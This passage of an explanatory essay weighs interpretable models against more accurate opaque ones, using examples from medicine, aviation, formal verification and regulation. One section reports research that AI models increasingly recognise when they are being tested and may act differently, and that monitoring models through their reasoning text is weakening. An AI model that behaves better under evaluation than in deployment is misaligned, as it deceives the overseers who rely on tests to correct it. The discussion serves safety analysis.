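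Caruana accepts part of this. Slides from a 2022 talk describe the original pneumonia model as correct for insurers but needing repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. For treatment decisions, though, Caruana also wants the model to be readable. In an earlier talk, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

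People still disagree about whether a trial can replace reading the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the patients in a trial of 1,000 have asthma, and that sending them home raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. The model would cause about five extra deaths. With an overall death rate near 11%, chance alone typically changes the total by about ten. The trial could therefore easily miss the problem unless someone examined the asthma patients separately, whereas reading the rule would reveal the fault before anyone was harmed.

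An expert who reads a model's rules and removes one because it conflicts with medical theory is relying on that theory, and the mastectomy example shows that such theories can be wrong. The repaired model therefore needs a trial too.

People who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. The participants were not experts auditing a model before deployment, but the result is a reason not to assume that auditors will find a fault because it is visible.

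### A break-even calculation

How much good must reading do to justify a less accurate model? All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

Suppose an opaque model makes errors in 2.0% of cases and a readable one in 2.4%. In 10,000 cases, that is 200 errors against 240. If every error does the same harm, the readable model matches the opaque one only if people who read its rules can fix at least 40 of the 240 errors, or one sixth. In general, if the opaque model's error rate is p and the readable model's is r, the share they must fix is (r − p)/r.

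Errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose that missing a serious illness is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The table compares the opaque model with two possible readable models that each make 240 errors.

| Model | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 50 | 150 | 200 | 650 |
| Readable, with few misses | 40 | 200 | 240 | 600 |
| Readable, with many misses | 80 | 160 | 240 | 960 |

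The first readable model is already better than the opaque one, even though it makes more errors. To match the opaque model, the second would have to cause 310 fewer units of harm, which would take repairs that let it catch 31 of the 80 illnesses it misses.

Reviewers will not find every error. Assume again that the harms are equal, and suppose that 40% of the readable model's errors come from faults visible in its rules. Reviewers must then find and fix about 42% of those errors to remove one sixth of the total (0.42 × 0.40 ≈ 0.167). If only 10% of the errors come from visible faults, reviewers can't remove one sixth of the total even if they fix all of them.

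The comparison must also include what the effort of reviewing the readable model would achieve elsewhere. If the same effort spent on extra testing could remove 20 of the opaque model's 200 errors, the review would have to remove a quarter of the readable model's errors, from 240 down to 180, to match it.

If the network stays in use and the rules only describe it, imperfect fidelity makes the rules less useful to read. Rules with 95% fidelity disagree with the network in 500 of 10,000 cases, which is more than its 240 errors. In the worst case, the rules are right wherever the network is wrong, so reading them reveals none of its mistakes. Guaranteeing that the rules reproduce at least 40 of the errors requires at most 200 disagreements, or at least 98% fidelity.

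The calculation so far favors the opaque model because it counts only errors that a test can measure. The asthma rule was wrong, but it looked correct on the test data. Suppose both models share a hidden fault of this kind that affects another 0.5% of cases, which raises the true error rate to 2.5% for the opaque model and 2.9% for the readable one. If reviewers find and repair the fault in the readable model, its rate falls to 2.4%, below the opaque model's 2.5%, even though its measured accuracy has not improved. This is the best argument for accepting lower capability, and it applies mainly where the data reflect past decisions, as medical and court records do.

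### Matching the evidence to the hazard

Safety engineers usually require stronger evidence when a failure could cause more harm. They would require much stronger evidence for a system that steers an aircraft than for one that recommends films, even if both used the same network.

European guidance for large airplanes sets target rates for failure conditions according to their severity. The last column of the table shows how many hours a system would have to run without failure to give 95% confidence that it meets the target. It uses a standard approximation, 3 divided by the target rate.

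| Severity | Target, failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

A fleet or a simulator could produce 300,000 hours of testing fairly quickly, but no test program could produce three billion realistic hours. For the worst hazards, engineers rely on the system's structure as well as tests. Aviation standards require more rigorous software development and checking as the possible harm grows, and they don't assign the software a failure probability.

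In one design, an opaque network flies the aircraft while a simple controller monitors it and takes over if the aircraft approaches a limit. If the network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the backup failed to catch one in 100,000 of those errors, the combined rate would be one uncaught error in a billion hours. Only the backup would have to be readable or proved correct, so the network would lose no capability in normal operation. This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent, which they would not be if a faulty sensor gave both systems false readings.

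The approach also depends on knowing the hazards in advance, and readable rules are most useful for finding hazards that nobody has anticipated. An engineer can build a monitor for excessive bank angles because everyone knows they are dangerous. Nobody on the pneumonia project had thought to monitor for the asthma rule until the rule learner produced it.

### What regulators ask for

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning systems that assist or work with people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for "learning assurance". This means evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, that the model works on new data, and that the version installed in the aircraft keeps the properties of the one they tested. EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as timely information about an output for a pilot, or records that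 help an investigator reconstruct an accident.

According to the paper, it may not be possible to open the "black box" far enough, so developers may address the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications that build on this work. Under this approach, explainability is one part of the evidence, but developers don't have to write out a network's behavior as rules.

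The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also accepts other evidence. In 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. The system correctly identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who didn't.

Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers describe the model and its data, report its performance in relevant patient groups, and plan how they will monitor it in use. In 2024, the FDA and British and Canadian regulators jointly issued transparency principles that encourage developers to share a model's logic when it is available.

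US law rewards readability in one respect. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. A developer of a risk score based on patient records may therefore face fewer requirements if doctors can check the reasoning behind the score. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

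The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general requirement. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also provide for human oversight, document the system's general logic and key design choices, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. For many high-risk uses, people affected by a decision can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

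An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Aviation has its own legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

None of these documents requires extractable rules. A developer can meet the Act's requirement for interpretable output without making the whole model readable. But a low-fidelity explanation would be a poor basis for the human oversight that the Act also requires.

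### Models that suspect a test

Testing is the main alternative to reading a model, but it is less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested. The pneumonia model can't, because it receives the same 46 features for every patient and none of them shows whether the prediction will affect anyone's care. A general-purpose model reads instructions, files and websites, any of which may reveal that it is being tested.

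The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers commonly monitor a model by having another model review its actions and the reasoning text it writes. This works only if the text shows what the monitored model is planning.

Leading models have also become better at recognizing tests, but suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's estimate of how often it does. Investigators used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases in which a sense of being tested influenced a concrete choice. They found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for the company's Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.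 The figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect.

If a model behaves better during tests than in use, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Complete rules would reveal it, because a reader could see what the model does in situations the tests didn't include. Rules would therefore be most valuable for general-purpose models, but nobody can yet extract them from those models.

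### Proving properties of a small network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network is safe in a particular respect without being able to read it. Suppose a network has one unit, u = max(0, x − 1), and an output y = 3 − 2u. If x lies between 0 and 2, then x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, u lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 1 and 3. The output can't fall below 1 for any of the infinitely many allowed inputs, even though nobody has explained what the network is for.

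Bounds like these can become too loose in larger networks. If two units both compute max(0, x) and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But a method that tracks each unit separately, with both between 0 and 2, can only place the difference between −2 and 2. An exact method must consider combinations of which units are on and off, and 300 units have 2^300 combinations, though practical tools rule out most of these without checking each one.

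In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of experimental neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. They also found an input for which one of the networks violated a required property. These opaque networks had replaced a complete set of explicit rules, stored as a table of more than two gigabytes, because the table was too large for the aircraft's computer. The 45 networks, with 300 units each, take up only a few megabytes.

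Such a proof covers only the property that someone has written down. A condition about the distance and speed of another aircraft is easy to state, but a condition about a camera image is much harder because nobody can define mathematically which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Proofs also become harder as networks grow, and a network with 300 units is tiny compared with a language model.

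A readable model can make proofs easier. Gamal El-Din and colleagues proved stability for a larger share of the answers from their rules than from their network. But a developer who needs one particular guarantee may be able to get it from a small opaque network and keep that network's accuracy.

### Letting an opaque model write the software

An opaque model could also write an ordinary program for people to deploy in its place. People can read the program, at least in principle, and a proof checker can confirm its properties without anyone having to trust the model.

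Until recently, the proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project turned these tests into formal statements about every allowed input, which Claude then proved.

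The proofs have about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read them, because proof-checking software verifies each step. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and rely on a model of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system. They show that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program that controls an infusion pump could meet all of these conditions and still deliver the wrong dose.

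A proof of correct behavior needs a full description of that behavior. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published specification. This is a stronger result, but it was possible only because people had already agreed on what zlib should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the method, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

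Proving that a program meets its specification wouldn't necessarily catch the error in the pneumonia case. Suppose a model writes a program that calculates risk, and its specification is the formula that best fits the records. The proof would confirm that the program follows the formula exactly, including the part that lowers the calculated risk for patients with asthma. A specification could forbid this, but only if somebody already knew about the problem.

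For a task with a clear specification, such as a communication protocol or many kinds of controller, verified software removes much of the need to extract rules from a network. The people responsible still have to read the specification, but it may be far shorter than either the program or the proof. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognizing tumors or translating speech, which is why developers use neural networks for those tasks.

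### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A controller with a few meaningful inputs usually loses little capability when it is designed to be readable. If a short program or a decision tree performs as well as the network, operators should deploy it because it is easier to check and repair. If the readable controller is slower or less comfortable but safer in unfamiliar conditions, a safety-critical operator should normally accept that loss. An opaque controller is easier to justify when it performs much better and a simple, verified backup can prevent the worst outcomes.

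The judgment is different for risk scores in medicine and criminal justice. Their inputs are often readable, but the data reflect earlier decisions about treatment or policing, so a high test score may hide a fault like the asthma rule. Accepting a small loss of measured accuracy for a readable model is reasonable here, provided that qualified people review the model and someone measures the results after deployment. If a readable model is still much less accurate after a serious attempt to build one, insisting on readability could harm more people than it protects. A trial comparing the two models in use would then be better evidence than either the gap in test scores or the plausibility of the rules.

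No readable equivalent of a leading language model exists yet, so operators who need a general-purpose model can't choose one. Training with sparse weights takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training, and it yields circuits for particular behaviors rather than rules for the whole model.

The operator can decide what such a model controls. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions. An ordinary program could check each draft against the patient's allergies and a maximum dose. If the limit for a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the program would allow up to 300 milligrams for a child who weighs 20 kilograms and block a draft for 3,000. The program is short enough to read and simple enough to prove correct, and adding it does not reduce the language model's ability. It would still allow a safe dose of a drug meant for a different disease,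 so a doctor or another system would have to check the diagnosis.
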